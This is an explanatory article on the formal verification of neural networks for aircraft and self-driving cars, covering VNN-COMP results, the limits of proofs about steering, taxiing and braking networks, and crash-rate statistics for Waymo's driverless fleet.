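In 2017, Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a property is NP-complete. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of them, where "fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody has found such a method in more than fifty years, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

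The proof translates logic puzzles into networks. A puzzle of the kind called 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of conditions, each with three alternatives, such as "a or b or not c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c))

equals 1 if this condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Further units exclude values between 0 and 1. For example, ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) is zero only at the two ends of that range. The puzzle then has a solution exactly when some input makes the network produce a certain output. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle fast.

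This is a worst-case result, and it means better hardware alone won't solve the problem. If every undecided unit doubles the work, a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more units. But the networks that engineers want to verify may not be worst cases. The 2026 competition even included 100 networks built from 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved them all.

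The result also applies only to verifiers that always reach an answer. Interval arithmetic takes roughly twice as long as running the network once, whatever the network's size, but it may return "unknown".

Verification is even harder for recurrent networks, which feed their own results back in as they process a sequence. Bollig treats the question of whether any sequence leads to a given result as undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it in every case. A driving network that uses only the last few seconds of video avoids this problem, because engineers can write it out as one larger network without feedback.

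### ACAS Xu

Katz and colleagues tested their method on the 45 collision-avoidance networks of ACAS Xu, which became the field's standard example. There is one network for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values for the time until the aircraft lose safe vertical separation. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers and about 13,000 parameters (the weights and constants learned in training). All 45 fit in less than 3 MB, whereas the table of precomputed advice they replace took up gigabytes.

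The networks reproduce the table imperfectly, so the researchers wrote ten properties and tried to prove them with a verifier called Reluplex. One property says that if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". Another forbids the same advice if the other aircraft is directly ahead and flying away, but more slowly than the aircraft using the network.

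According to Ladner and colleagues, the original proofs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. Other groups couldn't easily try to do better. *DNNV* (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, 2021) reports that the properties were written into the verifier's code and the networks were stored in a special format, so each group had to convert them first. The paper's program translates between such formats and raised the share of existing test problems that verifiers could accept from 30% to 74%.

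Researchers now check four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 tasks. In 2026, three tools solved all of them within the limit of 116 seconds each. One of the three, PyRAT, took one to three seconds on each of the first 45 tasks.

Of the 186 results, 139 were proofs. In the other 47, the verifiers found inputs for which the network violated the property. These violations are not necessarily dangerous, because some of the properties restrict the network's scores rather than the advisory the system issues. A newer set of 50 tasks tests ACAS Xu networks for monotonicity, and four tools found a counterexample in every task. Engineers can examine the distance, angles and speeds in each counterexample and judge whether the advice would have been bad.

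The physical inputs also make the proofs easier. "Directly ahead" is a small range of angles, so a requirement about aircraft becomes a box in the five-dimensional input space, which a verifier can split into smaller boxes and check one at a time. A pedestrian detector has neither advantage, because no simple range of pixel values corresponds to "a pedestrian ahead" and an image has too many pixels to split up this way. Even for ACAS Xu, the proofs cover only what the networks do with the five numbers, not whether the sensors measured them correctly.

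### How far do today's tools reach?

VNN-COMP, the competition that Ladner and colleagues describe, has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Its organisers run all the tools on rented computers of equal cost. Each task gives a tool a network, a property and a time limit for proving the property or finding a counterexample. Eleven teams submitted tools in 2026. Eight did so in 2025, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

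The main track in 2026 had 3,373 tasks on 467 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. It combines linear relaxation with branch-and-bound and runs on graphics processors. Another entrant, SuperSimple, used bound propagation without splitting to show how much the simple method can prove. It proved 544 properties.

The 94% depends on which tasks were chosen, so a verifier may not succeed on 94% of the networks an engineer might bring to it. Nearly a third of the tasks concern small text classifiers with 30 inputs and about 4,000 parameters. The people who propose the tasks also choose their difficulty. For some image classifiers, they removed the tasks a basic method could already prove, which lowers the share solved. For others, they chose very small sets X, which raises it. The table shows some of the task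 sets.

| Task set | Parameters per network | Inputs | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Small photographs in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| German traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 36 of 45, none of them proofs |
| Indoor objects seen by a moving camera | 0.5 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 99 of 100 |
| Large photographs (VGG16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
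| Distance to a vehicle in artificial images | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 (one tool reports 200) |

VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, and the winner still proved all 18 of its properties. The tasks range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input numbers, with an average of 20 minutes for each. If only a few pixels change slightly, most units in the network keep the same sign, so the verifier has few units to split. Tools can process a network of this size, but this result doesn't show that they could prove a demanding property of it.

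The sets can be very small. In the indoor-camera tasks, the camera can move or turn slightly, for instance by a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance a car travelling at 20 m/s covers in half a millionth of a second. In the traffic-sign tasks, where every pixel can change by between 1 and 15 brightness levels, the tools found many counterexamples but no proofs.

The artificial vehicle images apply, on a small scale, the idea of verifying perception on simulated streets. One network generates a camera image of a vehicle at a chosen distance, and another estimates the distance from the image. The verifier analyses the two together, so X consists of five numbers, one for the distance and four that vary the surroundings. The best tools proved 8 of the 21 properties and refuted 12. The images measure at most 64 by 64 pixels, and a proof covers only images that the first network can generate. Still,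 choosing X this way lets a verifier check properties about distances in metres, which isn't possible when X is defined by changes to individual pixels.

### Driving networks and transformers

Companies rarely publish the size of the networks in their cars. NVIDIA says that Alpamayo 1, an open driving model it released in January 2026, has ten billion parameters. Developers are meant to derive smaller networks from it for vehicles, so deployed networks may have far fewer parameters. But Alpamayo 1 is about 70 times as large as VGG16 and more than 100,000 times as large as the vision transformers in the competition. The 640 by 480 camera image from the braking example also has 300 times as many input values as the photographs given to those transformers.

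The comparison with transformers matters more, because Alpamayo 1 is built around one. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and, in a step called attention, calculates how much weight each patch should give to every other patch. Attention multiplies numbers from one patch by numbers from another to get scores, then applies the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) states that these multiplications and the softmax make transformers harder to verify than older networks, and describes transformer verification as underexplored.

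Splitting input ranges into cases reduces relaxation error less effectively for a product than for a ReLU. Once the sign of a ReLU's input is fixed, the ReLU is linear and its relaxation error disappears. For the product of two numbers a and b that both lie between 0 and 1, the tightest linear bounds allow any value from 0 to 0.5 at a = b = 0.5, where the true product is 0.25. Halving both ranges creates four cases and reduces the largest error to a quarter of its original size, but no number of splits removes it entirely. Attention layers contain very large numbers of such products.

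Softmax also makes verification harder because each attention weight depends on all the scores. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) presents a method that finds the tightest bounds possible when all that is known about each score is its own range, and reports that the method leads to many more successful proofs. Its tests used small attention networks that classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The paper adds that exact methods do not scale to full softmax attention.

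The two transformers in VNN-COMP have only two or three layers, and they classify about 60% of ordinary test photographs correctly. The tasks allow each pixel to change by 1/255 of its range. The competition's winner solved 123 of the 200 tasks, while another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. ACT may be right, but the task set excluded tasks with known counterexamples, so a tool that answered "proved" every time would probably also have received full marks. In other task sets, the organisers counted ten wrong answers from ACT.

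### Would a certification authority accept the proof?

Most verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million, because the format cannot store 100,000,001. Subtracting 100 million then gives 0, whereas subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1. A graphics processor may add up the products in a layer in a different order from an onboard chip, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on the two. The verifier also rounds in its own calculations, so a lower bound can come out slightly too high.

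Such differences are usually tiny, and they matter only when the output is close to the limit. In the worked example, f can be exactly 0, so the limit of −0.1 leaves plenty of room. If the property were f ≥ 0, the smallest rounding error could violate it even though the proof on paper was right. In 2020, Jia and Rinard, two researchers at MIT, used such errors to construct images that a network misclassified even though a complete verifier had proved it robust around them.

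The organisers of VNN-COMP changed their rules because of this problem. Earlier rules allowed counterexamples to miss the stated limits by up to a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. In 2026, a counterexample proved another tool wrong only if it met the specification exactly when the organisers ran the network on a fixed version of the software. Ladner and colleagues concede that borderline cases may still give different results on other systems. A developer would have to verify the network as it runs on the car's own processor, or leave a margin larger than any rounding error. PyRAT's developers say their tool allows for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

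Verifiers can themselves have bugs. The competition's organisers counted incorrect or unsupported answers from eight of the thirteen tools in the main track. The winner gave one, fourth-placed NeuralSAT gave 94, and an early version of Agate, which had a bug in the code that writes out counterexamples, gave 955. A false proof is more dangerous than an unfounded counterexample, which wastes an engineer's time. It is also harder to detect, because someone must find a counterexample or already know the right answer. To catch false proofs, the competition includes some tasks with hidden counterexamples.

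Even without bugs, a verifier can report a property as proved without having a proof. SobolBox, another entrant, samples many inputs and reports that a property holds if the sampled outputs stay far enough from the limit. Its developer describes these answers as unsound. For larger networks, two tools from Vanderbilt University can fall back on a statistical method that gives only a probability.

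A proof certificate, which is a record of the proof that a separate program can check, would reduce the need to trust the verifier. For the worked example, it would be the split on x1 − x2 and the two formulas, 2·x2 and x1 + x2, neither of which can be negative. Anyone can check these in a minute without knowing how the verifier found them. For a large network, the certificate may have to cover millions of cases, but the checking program can stay short enough that engineers could formally verify it. Several research groups are working on certificates. The organisers of VNN-COMP call requiring them a longer-term goal, so for now the competition accepts a tool's report that a property holds without checking the proof.

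Safety standards can require evidence that the verification tool itself is reliable. In aviation, engineers who want to skip other checks because a tool has verified the software must qualify the tool under DO-330, a companion document to DO-178C. They have to write requirements for the tool and show that it meets them in the environment where they use it. The amount of evidence they need depends on the software's level. ISO 26262 has a similar procedure for cars. Engineers ask whether a fault in the tool could let an error through and how likely they would be to notice. If they probably wouldn't notice, they have to qualify the tool, for example by testing it or assessing how its developers built it.

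Neural-network verifiers currently fit these rules poorly. Most come from university groups, which change them from year to year. Two developers built Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, in two months with an AI coding assistant. By the organisers' count, it solved 3,108 tasks in the main track with no wrong answers. That is good evidence that it works, but a reviewer would struggle to trace its code to written requirements. With certificates, engineers could qualify only the checker and leave the verifier unqualified.

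Some aerospace companies are trying out these tools. Collins Aerospace gave the competition three networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft part will last. One of the properties to verify is that the estimate stays within an expected range when the inputs lie in certain ranges. Seven tools solved all 62 of these tasks. The networks have at most 262,000 parameters and take sensor measurements as inputs, so verifying them is much closer to verifying ACAS Xu than to verifying a network that processes camera images.

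### Training networks that are easier to verify

Developers can make a network easier to verify through certified training. As the network learns, they calculate bounds on its outputs and adjust the weights to improve the worst output within those bounds, not just the output for the training image itself. This keeps the bounds tight in the finished network. Certified training lets the tools verify more networks and is the best reply to the claim that verification can't keep up with practical ones, but it makes the network less accurate.

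Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, trained six image classifiers with current methods and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The table shows four of the networks. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of photographs, and TinyImageNet has 200. "Proved" is the share of images for which the network's answer was right and provably stayed right under every permitted change.

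| Images and permitted change per pixel | Right on unchanged images | Proved | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wider network | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Ordinary networks misclassify fewer than 5% of the CIFAR-10 photographs. To get proofs that a network's answers stay the same when pixel values change by up to 8/255, which a person would barely notice, the developer has to accept a network that misclassifies 43% of the unchanged images. A pedestrian detector with that error rate would be useless, even if all its correct answers came with proofs.

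Of the two networks for changes of 2/255, the wider one is slightly more accurate, but the verifier proved less about it and timed out more than twice as often. If every timeout counted as a success, the wider network would score 74.6% and the narrower one 72.6%. The wider network may therefore be more robust, but a developer who needs proofs would have to choose the narrower one. Across all six networks, the timeouts alone used about 35 days of computing.

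A much smaller network can perform nearly as well if its task is simple enough. Another set of verification tasks in the competition uses a 275-parameter controller with six inputs for a simulated drone. The property to verify is that the controller brings the drone back to a stable state, and two tools solved all 80 tasks. The controller can be this small because it receives positions and speeds as numbers. A perception network has to extract those numbers from an image, and nobody has shown that a network small enough to verify can do this well enough for driving.

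## What has been proved about networks that drive?

Verifiers can handle some networks that only keep a car in its lane, since these can be far smaller than networks that must interpret a whole street. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, trained four networks to steer a simulated car directly from camera images. They then used bound propagation to calculate how far fog, darkness or a low sun could shift the steering. This is probably the closest anyone has come to a proof about an end-to-end driving network, though it proves less than it first seems to.

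### Four small networks that steer

Both roads in the study come from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. One is a highway loop, and the other is a 1.42-mile lap of an urban arterial road with tighter bends. The networks control only the steering, while a conventional controller holds the car at 20 mph. The researchers left out the arterial's two intersections.

Small networks are hard to train to drive well, so the researchers first trained a larger "teacher" for each road, with about 107,000 ReLU units, to copy a conventional program that follows the route. Whenever the teacher strayed from the route, the researchers added the program's correction to the training data. Smaller "student" networks then learned to imitate the teacher. Each road has one student trained only in clear conditions and one also trained in fog, at night and in low sun. The highway students have 5,152 and 15,456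 ReLU units. The arterial students are larger, with 50,944 and 101,888 units, because they needed larger images to stay in their lane.

To define the set X, the researchers rendered each position on the road twice from exactly the same viewpoint, for example once in clear conditions and once in fog. They then blended the two images pixel by pixel:

x(s) = (1 − s)·clear + s·fog

The strength s runs from 0 (the clear image) to 1 (full fog). The verifier has to cover every value of this one number, not independent changes to thousands of pixels. The blends include the fully foggy image, which a ball of pixel changes small enough to be usable does not reach.

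### From a lane to a steering angle

The lane is 3.5 m wide and the car 2.164 m, so a centred car can drift 0.668 m (2.19 ft) to either side before it leaves the lane. If a steering error δ lasts for T seconds at a constant speed v, the car drifts sideways by

y = v²·T²·δ/(2·L)

where L is the distance between the axles, here 3.005 m. At 8.94 m/s (20 mph) and with T = 1.85 s, an error of 0.84° uses up the whole 0.668 m. This angle is the steering tolerance. Ghalan and colleagues fitted T to the highway drives, using the steady steering error at which laps began to leave the lane, and used the same value on the arterial.

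The verifier checks 133 positions on the arterial lap, about 14 metres apart. At each position, it splits the range of s into 16 pieces and bounds how far the network's steering can deviate from its steering on the clear image. It accepts the network if the average deviation over the lap cannot exceed the tolerance in either direction, even when the fog's strength varies between positions.

Ten strengths at each of 133 positions would make 10¹³³ combinations, far more than anyone could test by driving. The verifier does not have to check each combination, because the worst possible average is the average of the worst deviations at each position. It only has to bound 133 × 16 = 2,128 pieces, which takes a few minutes on a graphics processor.

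### How the verdicts compared with the drives

The researchers had each network drive three laps under each condition at full strength. The table shows the car's largest distance from the lane centre and the verifier's result.

| Network | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, trained in clear conditions | 1.32 ft, accepted | Left lane, refused | Left lane, refused |
| Highway, trained in all conditions | 0.37 ft, accepted | 0.85 ft, accepted | 0.54 ft, accepted |
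| Arterial, trained in clear conditions | Left lane, refused | Left lane, refused | Left lane, refused |
| Arterial, trained in all conditions | 1.95 ft, refused | 1.00 ft, refused | 2.19 ft, accepted |

All six highway verdicts match how the networks drove. But the researchers chose their criterion on the highway, after rejecting networks that drove well under an earlier criterion based on the single worst image. The arterial is therefore the fairer test, and four of the six verdicts match there.

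In the other two cases, fog and night, the verifier rejected a network that stayed in its lane. No single strength of fog or darkness took the network's average error beyond the tolerance. However, the researchers found patterns of changing strength that took it to 1.18 times the tolerance in fog and 1.21 times at night, so a sound verifier had to reject the network. Such a pattern might combine thick fog at one position with clear air 14 metres further on, with each strength chosen to push the steering the same way. Real fog is patchy but unlikely to vary in this way, so these rejections may be overcautious.

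The accepted arterial case is more worrying because the car drifted 2.19 ft from the centre in low sun, the most it was allowed to drift. The network that failed verification never drifted more than 1.00 ft at night. The researchers also trained sixteen more networks for the arterial in all conditions, and none passed a stricter driving test, so the one in the table may have been a lucky result.

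### Did the failures lie between the test cases?

The study's main claim is about the arterial network trained only in clear conditions. At full strength, its average steering error was 0.69 of the tolerance in fog and 0.37 in low sun, so it would have passed a check that used only full-strength images. The error was larger at intermediate strengths, reaching 1.01 times the tolerance at s = 0.41 in fog and 1.87 times at s = 0.60 in low sun. Ghalan and colleagues say this explains why the car left its lane on every lap.

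It can't be the explanation, because the car drove those laps at full strength and never received an image with s = 0.41 or s = 0.60. The figures for the conditions in which the car failed, 0.69 and 0.37, are both within the tolerance. The criterion therefore missed both failures at the strength where they happened, and the verdicts were correct only because the error was too large elsewhere in the range. The same seems to be true of one highway verdict. In low sun, the verifier rejected the network trained in clear conditions only because of a pattern of changing strengths, although the car had left its lane at a constant strength.

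One likely reason is the averaging. Suppose fog turns the steering by twice the tolerance at ten consecutive positions, about 16 seconds of driving, and has no effect elsewhere. By the study's formula, the car would leave its lane after 1.3 seconds if it didn't correct itself, but the average over 133 positions would be 0.15 of the tolerance. Errors to the left on one bend and to the right on another also cancel out. So even in the simulator, an accepted network has not been proved to stay in its lane.

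Another reason may be that the verifier measures deviations from the network's steering in clear conditions rather than from correct steering. This network drifted up to 1.37 ft in clear conditions. In full-strength fog, 0.69 of the tolerance corresponds to another 1.51 ft. If both deviations occur at the same place and in the same direction, they total more than 2.19 ft. Once the car has drifted, its camera also records the road from positions that the verification did not cover.

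The network may still steer worse in moderate fog than in thick fog. Testing this would require driving the network at s = 0.41, and the researchers leave such tests to future work. The experiment should be easy to run, since the simulator could render both images at every step and give the network the blend. The fog result is also sensitive to the fitted constant T. If T were 1.84 s instead of 1.85 s, the fog figure would fall from 1.01 to below 1. At 1.5 s, a typical human reaction time that the researchers cite, it would be 0.66, while the low-sun figure would still be 1.23.

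The blends raise a further doubt because no camera took them. If full fog hides a distant bridge, the half-strength blend still shows it at half contrast, however far away it is, whereas in real, thinner fog, contrast fades with distance. The researchers had earlier tried a mathematical model of fog whose images resembled the simulator's, but they dropped it because the networks reacted much more strongly to it. Similar-looking fog can therefore change the steering in different ways, and nobody has checked whether a blend at s = 0.41 affects a network as moderate fog would.

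### Networks that receive positions and speeds

The images in these proofs are fixed in advance, so the steering at one position has no effect on what the camera sees at the next. In a closed-loop proof, the network's output moves the vehicle, which changes the network's next input. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) point out in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* that robustness on individual images does not determine what happens over many steps. A steering error too small to matter in one image can take a vehicle off the road if it persists.

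Early work covered neither cameras nor the closed loop. In *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (2017), Cheng, Diehl and colleagues examined a network that suggests highway manoeuvres. Its 84 inputs describe the car's own speed, the nearest vehicles and the road, and the proofs assume they are all correct. The requirement was that the network never suggest moving quickly to the left when another vehicle is on that side.

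The researchers trained several versions on the same data, and not all of them were safe. The largest leftward speed that a version could output ranged from 0.47 to 2.11 m/s, and at 2.11 m/s a car crosses a 3.5-metre lane in under two seconds. For the largest version, with four layers of 60 units, the verifier ran out of time before it found the maximum. It did prove in about three hours that the speed never exceeds 3 m/s, but that limit is too high to protect the car alongside.

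In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) analyzed the decisions of a network that brakes, coasts or accelerates behind another car, together with the car's resulting motion. They first proved which accelerations are safe in each situation, much as in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. A safe acceleration in a safe situation always leads to another safe situation, so a car that starts safe stays safe on a trip of any length if the network always picks a safe acceleration. The verifier therefore only has to check one decision at a time.

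Their first network failed this check, and in simulations where the car ahead braked hard it crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs. The researchers retrained a smaller one, with two layers of 16 units, on many more emergency stops. It completed 1,000 test runs without a crash, but the verifier still found 11,059 regions of counterexamples, and simulations started from them produced thousands of crashes. A few came from the simulator's coarse time steps, but nearly all were real mistakes by the network. This is good evidence that verification can find dangerous behaviour that a sizeable test misses. The first network had no crashes in the same kind of test once the researchers added a guard based on their proof, which supports the use of guards.

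In *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, Nath, Yin and Chou (2025) train a small network to follow paths proposed by a large planning network, and prove that the vehicle stays safe as it follows them. They leave the planner itself unverified because, they say, verification tools can handle only a few hundred neurons, while such planners often have millions. The result is a library of verified paths, which the vehicle uses when it can do so safely. They tested the method in simulation and on a real wheeled robot.

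### A runway in 128 pixels

The best-studied network that guides a vehicle by camera is Boeing's experimental TaxiNet, which is used to steer an aircraft on the ground. TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline from an image, and a conventional controller uses these estimates to steer. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. The project's researchers searched for failures in a flight simulator and did not attempt a proof.

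In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), Sydney Katz (not the Guy Katz who worked on Reluplex), Corso and colleagues proved something about a small version of the network that receives grey images of 8 by 16 pixels. A second network, the generator, takes the aircraft's position and heading and generates the image the camera would see. The competition's artificial vehicle images were also made by a generator. Two more inputs vary details such as how much of a centreline dash is visible, so the verifier handles four numbers instead of 128 pixels.

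The researchers then divided all positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, the verifier bounded the steering over every image the generator can produce there, and the researchers used these bounds to calculate which cells the aircraft could reach next. By repeating this step, they proved that an aircraft that starts anywhere on the runway, pointing roughly straight ahead, stays within the runway's edges, which are 10 metres to either side of the centre. It also reaches the area around the centreline within 16 seconds and remains there.

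All of this depends on the generator, which was trained on 10,000 simulated images of one 200-metre stretch of runway. The researchers measured how closely it could reproduce those images, but not how well it would represent rain or another airport. They also had to narrow the range of the two extra inputs because the generator produced faulty images near the limits. *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022), which deals with aircraft landing, uses a model of how the image of the runway forms instead of a trained generator.

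Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, analysed a larger TaxiNet, which has 24 layers and takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels. They replaced the camera and the network with a table of the network's error rates on 11,108 labelled images. When the aircraft was heading straight, for instance, the network was right in 67.5% of images and reported a turn to one particular side in 30.4%. A program then calculated the probability that the aircraft would leave the taxiway.

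This method works for a network of any size, but it proves nothing about the network. It assumes that the images are representative and that conditions don't change. It also treats errors at successive steps as independent, which gives the error with a 30.4% probability at each step only a 0.26% probability of occurring five times in a row. But if a shadow on the taxiway causes the error, the next four images will probably contain the shadow too, and the true probability could be many times higher.

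### Stopping for an obstacle

In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) applied the same idea to a simulated car that must stop before a stationary obstacle. One network estimates the distance from a camera image of 32 by 32 pixels, and another uses that estimate and the car's speed to decide how hard to brake, 20 times a second. A generator again replaces the camera. The researchers divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and left 38% of them undecided.

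In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) proved that, with grey images, the car always stops in time from 6,536 of the 10,000 cells, and they found collisions from the other 3,464. Part of their method works backwards from the collision to the states that could lead to it. The computation took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor.

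The numbers depend heavily on the choice of starting states. *Closing the Loop* (2026), which describes the same system, gives starting distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s. The simulated car slows at 2.53 m/s² even when the network applies no braking, and at 7.93 m/s² under full braking. From these figures, we can calculate that whatever the network did, the car would stop in time from about 39% of the starting states and hit the obstacle from about 32%. The proof is therefore informative about the network only for the remaining three-tenths. No controller could have prevented most of the 3,464 collisions, so those don't count against the network.

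The generator for the grey images varies them through four inputs that have no clear physical meaning and, according to *Closing the Loop*, range only 0.01 either side of zero. For colour images, Akinwande and colleagues trained a new generator whose extra inputs stand for physical conditions such as lighting, so a reader can tell what the proof covers. They verified 4,677 cells with it, found collisions from 3,498 and had not yet decided 1,825. They acknowledge that nothing formally connects the generator to a real camera. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) uses a simpler generator that draws one image per state, which makes verification easier but leaves out changes in lighting.

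The colour result also required a simpler distance network. In ten hours of computing, the verifier proved 120 cells for a convolutional network, a common older design for images, but only 10 for the original network, which uses attention. The original network has an average distance error of 0.17 m, compared with 0.38 m for the convolutional one, so developers would have to give up accuracy to get most of the proofs.

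### What the proofs have covered so far

| Study | Network | Inputs | Property | Closed loop? | Simulated or real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | 40 to 240 units | 84 numbers about traffic and road | No fast move towards a vehicle on the left | No | Simulated |
| Katz and colleagues | Small TaxiNet, plus a generator with 1,024 units | Grey images, 8 × 16 | Stays on the runway and reaches the centre | Yes | Simulated |
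| Păsăreanu and colleagues | 24 layers, replaced by error rates | Colour images, 360 × 200 | Probability of leaving the taxiway | Yes | Model based on stored images |
| Prebet and colleagues | 32 units (second network) | Positions and speeds of up to five cars | Never hits the car ahead (refuted) | Yes | Simulated |
| Nath and colleagues | Small path-following network | Path to follow | Vehicle stays safe along the path | Yes | Simulated, and a small real robot |
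| Akinwande and colleagues | 98,000 parameters for distance (colour version), 700 units for braking | Images, 32 × 32, and speed | Stops before a stationary obstacle | Yes | Simulated |
| Ghalan and colleagues | 5,152 to 101,888 units | Colour images, 84 × 28 or larger | Average steering change within tolerance | No | Simulated |

None of these proofs covers a closed-loop system with a real road camera. The work on Audi's steering network used real motorway images, but it covered only one output at a time. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026), a review of this field, notes that few studies handle camera images directly.

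The tasks are also much simpler than ordinary driving. The obstacle in the braking study never moves, and the steering study has no traffic. Where other cars move, as in the work by Prebet and colleagues, the network receives their exact positions and speeds. No study seems to have proved, in closed loop, that a network using camera images will detect a pedestrian stepping into the road and stop the car in time. No such proof seems to exist for an intersection either, or for a network that controls both steering and speed from images.

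## How much confidence can testing and road miles give instead?

Waymo's driverless taxis stop for pedestrians every day in several American cities, although nobody has proved that they always will. The evidence for their safety comes from counting crashes, which doesn't require defining a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Crash counts also cover the whole vehicle, including faults that nobody thought to specify. The strength of this evidence depends mainly on how rare the crashes are.

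### How many miles without a death?

Suppose a fleet causes λ deaths per mile on average, and the deaths are independent of each other. The probability that it drives n miles without a death is

e^(−λn)

If the true death rate is λ per mile, the probability of driving n miles without a death falls to 5% when λn is about 3. If the rate were higher than 3/n, that probability would be below 5%, so statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound on the rate.

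*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, uses this kind of calculation to examine whether test drives could show that self-driving cars are safe. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) miles, or about 275 million, without a death. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph.

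A fleet that does have deaths, or that wants to show an improvement, needs more miles. If H is the human rate and λ the fleet's true rate, Kalra and Paddock's formula for showing an improvement is

n = λ·(2.487/(H − λ))²

With a constant of 2.487, the fleet has an 80% chance of passing a test that a fleet no better than human drivers would pass only 5% of the time.

| What the fleet has to show about deaths | Miles needed |
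|---|---|
| No worse than humans, after no deaths | 275 million |
| No worse than humans, after one death | 435 million |
| No worse than humans, after two deaths | 578 million |
| 50% better than humans | 1.1 billion (1.8 billion by an exact calculation) |
| 20% better than humans | 11 billion |
| 5% better than humans | 215 billion |

Less severe outcomes need far fewer miles because they are more common. Reported injuries occur at a rate of 77 per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough. The human fatality rate also changes over time. It was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, and *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts it between 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014.

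### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance in the first row of the table. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The data on its own crashes come from reports that US law requires it to file, and the data on human drivers' crashes come from police records. The comparison covers only passenger vehicles on surface streets and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most.

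| Crashes involving | Expected of human drivers over the same miles | Waymo | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79 to 85%) |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% (77 to 85%) |
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85 to 99%) |

The counts are approximate, derived from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. The intervals, calculated here from those counts, account only for random variation in Waymo's crash counts, not for errors in the human benchmark.

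One possible source of such mistakes is unreported crashes. Waymo assumes that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, and raises the human crash rate to match. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for the other two outcomes, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are. But it also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its vehicle, even if the vehicle may have contributed. It counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms this, and marks the case as unknown if it can't get the report. Only three cases are confirmed, so three more would lower the reduction in serious crashes from 95% to 90%.

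The human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and people in old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles that Waymo worked on with the insurer Swiss Re. To account for car age, the study compared Waymo with human-driven cars of recent model years. Waymo had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for injuries.

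The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, made a more independent comparison and published the results in July 2026 with an announcement, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers read the reports of 736 crashes from all self-driving companies and judged which ones an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. According to Carrier Management (2026), only 22% met that standard, including 64 crashes of driverless Waymo vehicles in about 50 million miles. Waymo's rate was 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06. The researchers couldn't calculate rates for other companies, which don't have to publish their mileage. The Waymo rate still relies on the company's own mileage and crash reports.

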